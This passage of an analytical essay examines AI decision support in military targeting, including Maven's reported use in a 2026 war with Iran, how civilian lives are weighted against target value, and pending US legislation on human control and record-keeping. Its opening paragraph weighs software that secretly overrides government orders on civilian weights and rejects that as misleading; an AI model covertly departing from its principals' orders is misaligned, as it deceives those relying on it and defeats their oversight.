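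A "loyal" system can be one that follows its government's orders or one that favours its government's citizens. It can do the first without the second, because a government can order its software to count all civilians equally. Software that secretly counted them equally against orders would be impartial, but it would mislead the people relying on its recommendations, and the next secret change might be for the worse. It is therefore better to try to persuade the government to order equal weights.

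The government could give different orders for different tasks. It could let rescue-planning software put the country's own citizens first and still require targeting software to count civilians equally, since a duty to save compatriots doesn't include a right to kill other people. It could also have software rank the options twice, using different weights. War on the Rocks suggests using AI as a permanent critic that tests each targeting recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. In the three-option case, the raid ranks first with a weight of 0.1, and waiting ranks first with equal weights. Software could flag that disagreement for a person to decide. Options that rank first under both weights would need less argument.

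### Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System grew out of a 2017 Pentagon experiment that used AI to search drone footage. Palantir's software now combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven classifies targets and recommends weapons, and Claude helped it rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. Newsmax describes a demonstration in which Maven assessed the available forces and gave a commander options.

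Strategic importance is a target score, as defined above. The weight of a civilian life against that score matters just as much, but public accounts of the ranking don't include it.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. xAI's Grok also had a part in the Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer cited by Just Security. Palantir's technology chief, quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now planned twice as many in two weeks.

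War on the Rocks calculates that about 1,000 strikes on the first day of the war left roughly 86 seconds for each decision. This is the average time between strikes, not the time anyone spent deciding on one. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had nearly half an hour for each strike, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. The figure can still be used to estimate how many people an army would need to review strikes carefully at that pace. The Pentagon had been cutting its civilian-harm staff.

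A person's approval is also only as reliable as the information behind it. In early tests reported by Just Security, Maven identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Just Security also warns that operators under pressure tend to defer to software even when other evidence contradicts it. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

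Reporting cited by Just Security indicates that commanders bypassed warnings about the outdated intelligence behind the school strike. A check seems to have worked but been ignored, so the strike doesn't show that the software overruled anyone. Instead of relying on warnings, a system could refuse to rank any target with outdated records until somebody had confirmed what the building was for.

The record so far is not encouraging for supporters of military AI, who expect it to make strikes more precise. Trump's memorandum gives this as one of its purposes. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm increased after its introduction. The increase doesn't prove that the software caused it, since the number and type of strikes can change at the same time. Speed did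 not decide the war with Iran either. Nearly nine months after the war began, O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking American forces and shipping, and Feldstein said that leaders had confused the pace of strikes with victory.

### What the 2026 proposals would require

Trump's memorandum orders faster adoption of AI. It also requires testing, keeps commanders accountable and gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. It does not require anyone to state or check the weights on lives.

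Several senators proposed stricter rules. Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban autonomous lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but would let the defence secretary waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances if the system's error rate was no higher than that of trained people. An error rate that counts all mistakes equally treats killing a civilian as no worse than missing a fighter. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions people kill 10 civilians by mistake and miss 30 fighters, while software kills 20 civilians and misses 10 fighters. The software makes 30 errors and the people 40, so it would pass the error-rate test, although it kills twice as many civilians. It is better only if killing a civilian by mistake is less than twice as bad as missing a fighter.

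Adam Schiff's bill would require tests with a realistic civilian presence and a named commander answerable for each engagement or class of engagements. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would apply to more than weapons. It counts "intelligence support to lethal targeting" and decision support in time-sensitive operations as "high-consequence" uses of AI, so it would cover software like Maven. Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require the military to keep records of targeting decisions.

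The Senate Armed Services Committee put many of these ideas into its draft of the annual defence bill in June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require that people be able to supervise and stop the systems, and that the systems record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft bans AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon but not from nuclear targeting.

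The records could be the most useful part for anyone interested in weights. An auditor can calculate implied weights from real decisions if the records include the options the system rejected and the deaths it expected from each, but not if they include only the chosen target and a reason for it.

The House version asks the Pentagon to extend its policy to AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This is broader than a rule about autonomous weapons because it could also cover systems like Maven, which leaves the final approval to a person.

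Both approaches rely heavily on human judgment without defining how much is enough. The Senate draft bans lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). A critic of Slotkin's bill told Responsible Statecraft that leaving "appropriate" undefined creates a loophole. Just Security points out that none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of the harm an AI system may do to civilians, and none addresses the pace of strikes. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary calls for a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

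None of this was law by late November. The House passed its bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version to protest the Iran war, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Negotiators were still working on a joint text when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* appeared.

Hehir counts 130 governments that support a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, and the International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on those that target people. Hehir also wants clear human responsibility for every targeting decision and strict limits on where and how armies use these systems. An agreement confined to autonomous weapons would not cover software that recommends strikes for an officer to approve. Such software could still give every civilian it counted a weight of 0.05 without the officer knowing.
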